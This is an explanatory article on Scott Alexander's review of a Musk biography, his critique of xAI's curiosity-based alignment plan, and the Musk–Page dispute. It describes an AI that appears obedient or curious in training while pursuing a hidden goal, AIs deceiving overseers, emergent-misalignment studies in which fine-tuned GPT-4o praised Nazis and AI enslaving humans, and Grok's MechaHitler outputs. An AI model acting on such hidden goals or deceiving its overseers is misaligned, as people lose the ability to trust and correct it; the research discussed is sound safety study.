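# Scott Alexander's 2023 review of an Elon Musk biography, and Musk's conflicts over AI

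## Which book did Scott Alexander review, and what did he conclude about Musk?

In September 2023 the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed *Elon Musk: Tesla, SpaceX, and the Quest for a Fantastic Future*, a 2015 biography by the technology reporter Ashlee Vance. Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson's authorised biography, *Elon Musk*, came out the same week as the review, which Alexander subtitled "Not the new one, sorry". Alexander explained that he had started on Vance's book in July, before he knew that another was coming.

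The two biographies are easy to confuse because Isaacson's came out on September 12, 2023, a day before Alexander published *Book Review: Elon Musk* in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. The review's date comes from *Ashlee Vance*, an entry in a machine-made index of the newsletter's archive. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) released an audio version on September 22. Alexander later drew on Isaacson's book in *Highlights From The Comments On Elon Musk*, a post answering his readers, for some stories told by Max Levchin, an early PayPal executive, and for Musk's scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The review does not use Isaacson's accounts of Musk's quarrel with Larry Page of Google or of the founding of OpenAI.

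Musk first threatened to make Vance's life difficult and demanded the right to add footnotes to the book. Then he invited Vance to dinner, spent the first courses talking about the danger of artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task), and abruptly agreed to give him full access. Most of the evidence in the review therefore comes from people who talked to Vance with Musk's approval, a point several readers later raised.

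### Deadlines, physics and no hidden plan

Alexander wanted the book to explain a contradiction. Musk built the world's most advanced rockets and became its richest man, but he also picks needless fights with regulators, files hopeless lawsuits, mistreats employees he can't spare, and gave up one of the world's best-known brand names when he turned Twitter into X. People who dislike the contradiction tend to explain away one half of it. Some explain away the successes by crediting Peter Thiel for PayPal, saying NASA's money kept SpaceX alive, or pointing to the family's emerald mine. Alexander answers that the mine cost $50,000, yielded few emeralds and was in Zambia, which had no apartheid. Others explain away the mistakes as part of a strategy too deep for anyone else to understand.

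Alexander instead takes from Vance a theory about Musk's deadlines. When Musk takes on a project, he works out how fast it could go if the laws of physics were the only obstacle, and he at least half believes the resulting date. The project inevitably falls behind, and Musk seems to feel the delay almost as physical pain. He works twenty-hour days for months, looks for shortcuts nobody else would consider, and fires, berates or sues anyone who gets in the way. He still misses the date, but he finishes sooner than anyone else thought possible. A Tesla employee compared it to demanding that a car drive from Los Angeles to New York on a single charge, and getting it as far as New Mexico.

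It is hard to tell how sincere Musk's deadlines are, because his staff help set them. Employees told Vance that they give Musk very optimistic estimates because he yells at them otherwise. SpaceX's top managers drew up schedules they knew were impossible, which Musk then quoted to customers. When Vance reminded him that he had once planned to fly the Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, in 2003, Musk called the date ridiculous and said his only experience at the time had been in software.

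A boss who only demanded the impossible would lose good people for nothing. Alexander thinks Musk avoids this because he has enough technical knowledge to tell a task that everyone believes is impossible from one that really is. The review's best example is the actuator that steers the upper stage of the Falcon 1. A supplier quoted $120,000 for it. Musk laughed, said it was no more complicated than a garage door opener, and gave the engineer Steve Davis a budget of $5,000 to make one. Davis, who had never built a piece of hardware, took nine months to make it for $3,900, and it flew. Musk got his technical knowledge partly from textbooks and partly by pressing his own engineers with questions. One of them, Kevin Brogan, thought he was being tested until he realised that Musk was trying to learn from him.

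Alexander qualifies his praise of Musk, who seems to him to have an IQ above 150 on well-behaved physics problems but about 120 on "horrible fuzzy" ones. This gap isn't so strange, since different intellectual abilities correlate only weakly, at perhaps 0.2 to 0.4. One of his examples is Mars, where he can't see why a colony would grow larger than a base in Antarctica. Another is AI alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Alexander credits Musk with early concern about alignment but calls his plans bad.

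Alexander had hoped to find that Musk misbehaves only when it doesn't matter, but Vance's account of a failed Falcon 1 launch changed his mind. Musk publicly blamed the engineer Jeremy Hollman before anyone had investigated. The investigation later cleared Hollman, but by then he had confronted Musk and left the company. SpaceX was close to collapse at the time and Hollman was one of the people it most needed, so Alexander reasons that Musk's self-control can fail in any situation.

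Alexander also rejects the idea of Musk as a "4D chessmaster", except that Musk always works on the next product even while the current one is sinking the company. Otherwise, he thinks Musk's mistakes were real mistakes and some of his best moves were accidents. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, wasn't in anybody's plan for the company's first decade; Musk took up the idea in 2014 after another entrepreneur, Greg Wyler, proposed a partnership. Musk also didn't pick easy industries. The banker Andrew Beal had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into a private rocket company that never launched anything, and the electric-car firm Better Place raised about ten times as much money as Tesla and then failed.

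Alexander cites those failures as proof that rockets and electric cars were not easy ways to make money, but they also show how many well-funded people lost. By Alexander's own account, Musk came close to bankruptcy several times and escaped through amazing luck. A single survivor is poor evidence of how much Musk's temperament contributed to the outcome.

### One in a thousand, one in ten million

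Alexander puts Musk at 1 in 1,000 for intelligence, which leaves some 300,000 Americans smarter than he is, and at 1 in 10,000,000 for intensity. He supports the second figure with anecdotes. At nine, Musk stayed up for three days to finish a programming course meant to take six months. Though badly out of shape, he made it to the top of a mountain on a company bike ride, purple in the face, and a colleague said anyone else would have quit.

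One commenter, who goes by adderallposting, accepted the first number and attacked the second. If intensity at that level is 1 in 10,000,000, only about 30 Americans can match Musk, and the commenter didn't believe it. Suppose the figure is 1 in 10,000, and suppose intensity has nothing to do with intelligence. The chance of having both traits is then

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000,

and in a country of roughly 300 million people that again leaves about 30. So the milder estimate already makes Musk as rare a combination as his success seems to require, before anyone adds luck. Alexander's original pair, multiplied in the same way, comes to 1 in 10 billion, which is fewer than one person on Earth. He conceded the point. There must be very intense schoolteachers and plumbers, he wrote, and nobody ever thinks about them.

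The commenter's figure of 1 in 1,000 for Musk's intelligence looks shaky too, although Alexander let it stand. Isaacson reports that Musk scored 730 in math and 670 in verbal on the SAT. Musk took the test before 1995, when high scores were harder to get, and his total of 1400 would have put him above about 99.1% of test takers. Alexander first converted this to an IQ of 136 to 140, then corrected himself to 130 to 135 overall and 135 to 145 for math. He said the scores were about what he had predicted. But on the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, 1 in 1,000 corresponds to about 146, while 130 to 135 corresponds to between 1 in 45 and 1 in 100. With those odds, the commenter's calculation gives several hundred Americans who qualify. This hardly weakens the general thesis, since it leaves even more for intensity and luck to explain, but the figures are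 guesses and don't closely agree.

### What readers made of it

Many readers distrusted the witnesses. One suggested that graduates of elite universities might have other reasons to call a famously vain boss brilliant on the record. Another pointed to the threat Musk had made to Vance. Alexander replied by citing Levchin, who is a billionaire himself, mostly took Thiel's side against Musk at PayPal, and tells plenty of stories about Musk's bad decisions there. Levchin recalls that when his team was struggling with an Oracle database, which Musk didn't specialise in, Musk put his head round the door, gave a precise answer and left. The team checked the manuals and found he was right.

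It's a good reply, because Levchin has little reason to flatter. But his story is about software, where Musk began, and the doubters were asking about rockets. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and campaigner for Mars exploration whom the review had already cited, is a better witness on that subject. He says that Musk knew nothing about rockets in 2001 and everything by 2007. Alexander also argued from Musk's background. If an unknown man had grown up obsessed with engineering, had a father who made millions in the field, won a place in a Stanford PhD programme, sold a start-up and now worked at SpaceX, anyone would readily believe that he was an excellent engineer. Learning that he also ran Tesla shouldn't make that less likely.

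The most damaging comment came from a car engineer, BlueSilverWave, who had worked for several of Detroit's big manufacturers. These companies buy their rivals' new models and take them apart. He had seen an early Model X laid out on tables with its welds drilled out, and had compared Tesla parts side by side with other makers'. He concluded that Teslas "just aren't very good", citing inefficient structures in the models before the Model 3, shocking variation in dimensions, poor durability and a slow touchscreen. He did not criticise SpaceX. He thought Musk's genius lay in persuading investors to keep paying and customers to forgive faults that would get another company's chief executive fired. Tesla's market value gave some support to the point about investors. Another reader noted that Tesla was worth about 17 times as much as Ford while delivering less than a third as many cars, though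 a third reader got the ratio down to about 6 by counting Ford's debt. Alexander printed the engineer's comment without a reply. The engineer was an anonymous competitor, but he had handled the parts, and his criticism contrasts with the review, which quotes mostly Musk's staff on the quality of his judgement.

Space engineers were kinder. One who had worked on NASA's Orion spacecraft said that a fix needing an hour of work took six to twelve months to get through the system. When someone objected that a spacecraft needs slow, careful planning to work the first time, Alexander replied that Musk had succeeded by doing the opposite. He admitted he didn't know whether everyone else was foolish or only a few people like Musk could make that approach work. Readers, none of whom claimed to have examined Musk, also argued at length about his mental health without agreeing.

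The two posts drew little response outside the newsletter, and it came from The Motte, a discussion forum with roots among readers of Alexander's earlier blog. Two posters there discussed Musk's ability without offering new evidence about him. In the thread on *Highlights From The Comments On Elon Musk*, the opening poster argued that people who find Musk unimpressive have surrounded themselves with clever friends and forgotten what the average person is like. In the thread on *Book Review: Elon Musk*, a poster doubted that Musk is a genius in raw ability, but noted that tests measure little reliably at that level.

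### The forecast for Twitter

Alexander ended his review by asking whether Musk would succeed with Twitter, which he had bought in October 2022. He leaned towards yes, mainly because Musk had proved sceptics wrong before. People who knew finance had said he would fail at payments, the news and gossip website Gawker had put Tesla first on its list of the biggest technology flops of 2007, and sceptics had later doubted the Model S and reusable rockets. Vance was doubtful this time, because a social network depends on reading public taste and can't be fixed by organising engineers. Alexander weighed that against Musk's first year at Twitter, when he dismissed 80% to 90% of the staff with no visible harm to users, withstood competition from Facebook's Threads, and oversaw a marked improvement in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

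Readers disputed these points one by one. One noted that Twitter depended on advertising and that, by Musk's own account, advertising revenue had fallen 60% since the purchase. Musk blamed pressure from the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. But Alexander pointed out that if an unhappy pressure group can cost a company 60% of its advertising, the moderators who used to keep it happy were worth their salaries. Other readers answered that giving in to such pressure only invites more of it, or that advertisers had begun to leave as soon as Musk took over. Alexander had already contrasted Musk with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, saying that Zuckerberg prepares hard for hostile questions from Congress, whereas Musk would tell the questioners to get lost.

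A reader, Dan Lucraft, said that Community Notes had existed before Musk under the name Birdwatch and was leaving its test phase when he arrived. Alexander called this plausible but unproven, and said that if true it would remove Musk's biggest achievement at Twitter. Lucraft was right that the feature predated Musk, since Twitter had announced Birdwatch in January 2021. Alexander lowered his forecast because of these objections and reports from users that their experience of the site had got much worse. He called this his strongest change of mind from the discussion.

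In March 2025 Musk announced that xAI, his AI company, had bought X in a share deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt. He had paid $44 billion for it. Because Musk controlled both sides of the sale, the price is weak evidence of whether he did a good job. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026.

Another claim in the review has held up less well. "Musk never changes," Alexander wrote in his first paragraph, to justify reading an eight-year-old book. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), he shared a report from the writer Sam Harris, a friend of Musk's since 2008, that Musk's personality suddenly got worse around 2020. As an example, Harris says Musk lost a bet about the number of COVID cases in the United States, refused to pay and responded with personal attacks. Alexander took the report seriously enough to list possible explanations, but still recommended Vance's biography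 in the same post. A month later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2025* (2025), he quoted a Tesla employee who had found Musk polite and attentive in 2018 and thought something changed during the pandemic. The comment came from a Reddit thread and had since disappeared, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Harris's account, and both describe a change that happened after Vance's book came out in 2015.

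## What did Alexander think of Musk's plans for safe AI?

Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten mentions AI risk in only three places. In one, he reports without comment what Musk said about superintelligence at dinner with Vance. In another, he gives Musk "immense credit" for being one of the first backers of the alignment movement, when there was hardly any real AI to align. In the third, a parenthesis about Musk's intellect, he counts Musk among the first people to see the danger but describes his alignment strategy as "full of dangerous holes".

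That parenthesis is part of Alexander's contrast between Musk's skill with physics and his weaker judgement on fuzzy questions. Alexander considers the risk from AI "basically a physical-limits problem". Presumably he means that someone used to asking what the laws of physics allow will notice that they allow machines much smarter than people. What goals such a machine should have is a philosophical question, and Alexander finds Musk's philosophical opinions well-intentioned and sometimes deep, but often unsophisticated or wrong on key points. This would explain why Musk had a bad plan, but the review gives no argument that the plan is bad.

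Alexander had made the argument two months earlier, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), just after Musk presented xAI in a live audio discussion on Twitter. The company had no products yet, Fortune (2023) reported, and Musk said its purpose was to build a good AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) that would try to understand the universe. He said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but didn't think that was realistic. So he proposed a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI, which he expected to preserve humanity because humans are interesting. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

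### Are people interesting enough?

Alexander doubts that curiosity would make an AI treat people well, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies rarely benefit. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted about happy people and move on, as scientists did when they built colonies of contented rats and then went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander adds that leaving society intact would be an inefficient way to study it. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations that need few resources. Once it had learned enough, it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

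The particle accelerator is partly a joke, but the reasoning behind it is serious. Musk compares people with rocks when he says that Earth is far more interesting than Mars. An AI whose goal was to make the world as interesting as possible would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter, and people would have to be the most interesting option every time. Alexander's example is a race of sentient lizard-people, which might well look more promising to the AI after it had studied humans for a thousand years.

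Musk himself gave the fullest defence of the plan, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison. Patel raised nearly the same objection, that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This argument has some merit, because an AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth if nearly all the matter it could use lies elsewhere.

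In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), a point-by-point commentary on the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI that valued variety could just build robots that differ from one another. Musk also left open what sort of life people would have. When Patel remarked that curious humans haven't expanded the chimpanzees' territory, Musk said they had at least made protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for. Musk thought that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, but admitted he was talking about probabilities.

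### The empty solar system

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to make a maximally curious AI. Developers direct AIs by reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour during training earn the same reward, so the developer can't tell which one the AI has picked up.

Alexander imagines Musk rewarding an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. But its real goal is to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting humans would find it. Once the AI is powerful enough, it may destroy the solar system, because it can be completely certain of every fact about an empty one.

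Suppose the solar system contains 1,000 interesting facts and an AI knows 400 of them. An expedition that discovers 200 more raises the number of known facts to 600 and cuts the number of unknown facts from 600 to 400. The AI will send the expedition and earn the reward whether it has the intended goal of knowing as many facts as possible or has instead learned to leave as few as possible unknown. But emptying the solar system would bring both numbers down to about zero, which is a disaster by the first goal and perfect by the second. Alexander's phrase "maximize your knowledge" fits the first goal better, so his example works only if the AI has learned the second. This hardly weakens his argument, since his point is that the developer wouldn't know which goal the AI had learned.

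Alexander also wrote that an AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because new people would make the world more complicated. An AI that measures interest by mathematical complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are. Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to Musk's 2026 version of the plan, in which an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know where humanity is going. He wrote that this question is easiest to answer if humanity is going nowhere.

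Musk now has a partial answer to Alexander's objection. He told Patel that future AIs will learn by testing their designs against reality, and that nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done, and that good physicists had worked for the Nazis and the Soviets. Being right about physics doesn't give anyone good aims. Musk's better suggestion was to build tools for looking inside an AI and tracing where a mistake or an attempt at deception began, and he praised the rival company Anthropic for its work on this. The suggestion is sensible, but such tools would help with any goal, so they give no reason to choose curiosity as an AI's goal.

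### Orders before ideals

Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. He says that installing a goal is no harder for xAI than for anyone else, but that Musk's chosen goal, maximal curiosity, makes the problem harder to solve in practice. Companies can already sell AIs that follow orders, so they get years of practice with weak models before they have to control a strong one. A maximally curious AI would be less obviously useful for office work. Some researchers also hope to have an AI slightly smarter than humans solve alignment for them, but a curious one might prefer to study insects. Getting the goal slightly wrong could also be gruesome, because some of the goals closest to benign curiosity involve vivisection.

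Alexander's best argument is that orders can be reversed. Musk could order an obedient AI to be maximally curious, see what happens and tell it to stop, but he couldn't take the decision back if he made the AI curious from the start. Alexander writes that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but that he would still be choosing the AI's goal, in a roundabout way he could never correct. Alexander would put off choosing a final goal, and he hopes for a world where many people have AIs with different orders and governments keep the peace much as they do today.

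All of this assumes that developers can make an AI obey, and the problem of the empty solar system applies to obedience as well. An AI that only looks obedient while it is weak would earn the same rewards as one that follows orders. Alexander accepts this, and says the work that needs doing is getting AIs to follow any orders at all. Musk made a broader objection when he told Patel that it would be foolish to expect people to control something with a million times their intelligence, so the AI's behavior would eventually depend on its values. If he is right, Alexander's plan would only give people more time, which they could use to work out which values to give it.

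Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they reject both Musk's plan and Alexander's. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree with Alexander that nobody can install an exact desire in an AI. They also agree that an AI devoted to truth would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient means of producing truths. But they doubt that AIs can solve alignment on request. They argue that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a flawed one, and that an AI clever enough to find the solution could also deceive them. This objection counts against one of Alexander's reasons for preferring obedience, but not against his argument about reversibility.

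Alexander feels "deep affection" for Musk's plan and agrees that it's creepy to give an AI the morals of one culture. He argues that even people who like the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 should worry about making them permanent, since earlier generations would have made slavery permanent. He imagines telling some later AI to follow the morals that a blend of Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa and Peter Singer would hold if they were superintelligent and free of bias. Readers objected that Dostoevsky was an antisemite and King an adulterer. Alexander answered that he was mostly joking and hoped there would be better options.

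### Luigi and Waluigi

Musk also gave what he called the "morality inversion problem" as a reason for not programming morality into an AI. It is better known as the Waluigi effect, after the opposite of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's Super Mario games. The conjecture is that training an AI towards one character makes the opposite character easy to bring out. In Alexander's explanation, a goal is a direction inside the model, and a small disturbance can reverse it.

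Alexander thought the Waluigi theory had become famous mostly because it was funny. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it switch to quoting *Mein Kampf*. When he asked it to praise a series of historical figures and then Hitler, it refused. He was unimpressed by people who taught an AI to do the opposite of its usual behaviour and called the result a Waluigi. He added that if the effect were real, a curious AI would have a Waluigi too, one that loved boring moon dust and sterilised the Earth to get more of it. This last argument is the strongest because it holds whether or not the effect exists.

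In 2025 researchers did get a version of ChatGPT's model to admire Nazis. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described how his team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) on examples in which an assistant gives a novice insecure computer code without warning. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. Evans said sympathy for the Nazis was "pretty common". Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour. It didn't happen when the examples contained secure code, or when the user in them had asked for insecure code and given a reason.

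Two sets of experiments suggest that this is not a Waluigi, although it looks like one. If training a model to be good creates its evil opposite, a model without that training shouldn't have one. Evans found the misalignment in base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants, although his team had to phrase the questions like coding tasks to get usable answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, both became misaligned to a similar degree. When a different model was trained with reinforcement learning, the versions without safety training became more misaligned, which is the reverse of what the Waluigi effect predicts.

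Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in a misaligned one. They had identified the pattern with a tool trained on part of the text GPT-4o first learned from, which suggests that the persona came from human writing rather than from training in good behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a similar view. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds a different process, in which harmful fine-tuning weakens the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

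The best support for Musk is theoretical. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a language model as a group of smaller agents whose probabilities combine by weighted multiplication:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to an output $o$, $\beta_i$ is that agent's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Lee and colleagues prove that bringing out a Luigi in such a model induces a Waluigi. For example, suppose two agents have equal weight and each gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a kind reply over a cruel one. The combined odds are the square root of 4 × 4, which is again 4 to 1. If one agent moves to 64 to 1 while the combined odds stay the same, the other has to move to 1 to 4, so it now prefers cruelty. But this only works if the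 combined odds stay fixed, and developers train a model precisely to change them. Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy: bring the Waluigi out on purpose, then train against it. They show that in their model this reduces misalignment more than reinforcing Luigi alone. So even if Musk is right about the effect, he needn't give up on moral training.

Alexander was right to doubt the mechanism, but ChatGPT's good behavior was weaker evidence than he thought. Wang and colleagues undid such behavior with just a narrow set of bad examples and restored it with about 200 good ones. Like Alexander, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

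The experiments may also lend some support to Musk's later warning to Patel that making an AI say things it doesn't believe could drive it insane, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Fine-tuning on false advice did make models malicious, but the advice was also harmful, which makes it very different from the political tact Musk had in mind. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Su and colleagues found that training on a character's behaviour misaligns a model more than training on mere errors.

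### What xAI did with Grok

Nobody can yet test how a curious superintelligence would treat people, but Grok shows how well xAI can steer the systems it has. In July 2025, after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the episode as proof that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. It shows that an instruction to be frank had effects xAI didn't intend, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. By their own account, an AI's early training has little bearing on what it will pursue once it is far smarter.

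A truth-seeking AI also turned out to need someone to decide what is true, just as a moral AI needs someone to decide what is moral. In February 2025, users found that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI, said Musk had played no part, and noted that xAI had reversed the change once people pointed it out. To its credit, xAI publishes these instructions, which is why users could catch the change. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* describes a longer-term shift in Grok's answers. Earlier versions had named Trump, Musk and Vladimir Putin as the biggest threats to American democracy, but from April 2025 Grok avoided saying who spread the most disinformation on X.

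On paper, xAI's safety policy has become fairly conventional. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) covers malicious use and loss of control. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) adds a category for "concerning propensities", such as a tendency to deceive the user. The June 2026 edition describes the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". The goal of helpfulness is close to what Alexander asked for in 2023.

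Outsiders have harshly criticised the practice. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in January by a group that rates media for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and failed content moderation. The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes more than a million sexualised images, some of minors, to weakened safeguards that Musk reportedly encouraged. Mowshowitz quotes an anonymous former employee who told the news site The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX had a safety team, though Mowshowitz says both do.

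Most of these complaints concern ordinary harm from a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, also grades companies on whether they have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F on that question in the institute's December 2025 index, and that xAI came fourth of eight overall, with a grade in the D range. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI seventh. These results fit Alexander's remark that the basic problem is no worse for Musk than for his rivals, but they also suggest that xAI has been less careful than the leading companies.

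### Has Musk made extinction more likely?

Alexander's readers said little about AI when they discussed the biography, except for FractalCycle. Alexander introduced FractalCycle's comment as the view of serious effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. FractalCycle thought that Musk's effect on the risk of human extinction mattered far more than his cars or rockets, and that it had been harmful so far. The reasons given were that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI, and declined to activate Starlink for a Ukrainian operation. FractalCycle considered Twitter negligible by comparison. Alexander printed the comment without a reply.

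Alexander's judgement about AI holds if OpenAI has done more to make AI powerful than to make it safe, or if xAI "does anything big". The second condition was a guess, since xAI was only two months old in September 2023. Its safety record since then makes the guess look better. But a former employee quoted by Mowshowitz said that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with its competitors. A company that trails its competitors does less to bring superintelligence closer, unless its money and ambition push those competitors to hurry.

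FractalCycle also left out Musk's early support for alignment work, for which Alexander gave him "immense credit". That support should count, though nobody has shown how much it reduced the risk. OpenAI matters more but is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what Google and others would have built without it, which FractalCycle did not estimate.

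## What did Musk and Larry Page disagree about?

Larry Page, who co-founded Google and was still running it in 2015, used to be one of Musk's closest friends. He told Vance that Musk was "kind of homeless" in Silicon Valley and would email to ask for a bed. In 2014 Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Fortune collected these remarks when Isaacson published his biography, which describes how the friendship ended.

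In that account, Musk got his worry about AI from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whom he met at a conference in 2012. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from the biography, describes Hassabis's visit to the SpaceX factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to the list. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

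*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, reports that Hassabis said the Mars plan would work so long as the machines didn't follow people there. That objection is harder to dismiss, since a colony protects people from an asteroid but not from an enemy that can also build rockets.

A few weeks later Musk told Page about DeepMind, and when he stayed the night at Page's house, he brought up the danger of AI almost obsessively. Isaacson describes Page as dismissive. At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he tried to raise enough money to stop the sale. At a party in Los Angeles, he spent an hour in a closet on Skype with Hassabis, arguing that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

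### The quarrel in Napa Valley

Isaacson places their best-known argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Musk said that without safeguards AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental, and asked why consciousness in a machine would be worth any less. He called Musk a speciesist, someone who favours their own species because it is theirs. Musk replied that he was pro-human and liked humanity.

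Other witnesses place the debate in 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was a guest at the party, which he dates to July 18, 2015. He published his recollection in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), six years before Isaacson's book appeared. He remembers the debate starting after cocktails and continuing into the small hours as more people gathered to listen. Page called Musk "specieist" several times, meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

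Metz and colleagues also date the argument to July 2015, at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday, and they interviewed two of the guests. Musk and Page argued by a fire pit after dinner, with Page speaking in a whisper because of a vocal cord ailment. As the argument grew more intense, some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen. Many of the guests took it for another esoteric Silicon Valley debate. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". Alexander knew the story from Business Insider, and the passage he quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) gives the 2015 date but includes the retort that Isaacson places in 2013.

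The two friends may have had much the same argument at both parties. If it happened only once, 2015 is the better date, because an eyewitness names the day. Isaacson places the insult before Musk's attempt to keep DeepMind away from Google. But by July 2015 Musk had already tried and failed to stop that sale, and in May he had warned President Obama about AI. An insult in July 2015 therefore can't have turned him against Google's plans, though it may have hurried him into starting a rival laboratory, OpenAI, later that year.

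Musk gives the disagreement much more weight, testifying on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed the exchange at a meeting in 2015. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk also testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. This was already an "oft-told story", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk told it again in December 2026 on *God Coded*, a podcast from Tablet magazine. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), the exchange takes place at the Napa birthday party with many friends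 present, and Musk asks Page which team he is on.

Musk is the only source for the claim that Page said human extinction would be fine. Neither Tegmark nor Metz and colleagues report it. Musk is also the only source for his 2023 statement that Page wanted to build a "digital god". Isaacson names no witness for his account of the party. Musk gave the most damaging version eleven years after the event, in a lawsuit where it helped explain why he had funded a non-profit. It could still be accurate. Metz and colleagues report Page predicting that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win, but that prediction doesn't specify what would happen to the losers.

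Page appears never to have given his own account in public. The best substitute is Tegmark's. Tegmark isn't neutral, since he belongs to the movement for AI safety research and thought Page was outnumbered that night, but he writes about Page with affection and sets out Page's reasoning at greater length than anyone else.

Musk lost patience over the word "speciesist", but according to Musk, Page ended the friendship over an employee. In 2015 Musk helped recruit Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, as OpenAI's chief scientist, with a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. Musk testified that Page and Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that afterwards Page "refused to speak to me ever again". He had earlier told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed".

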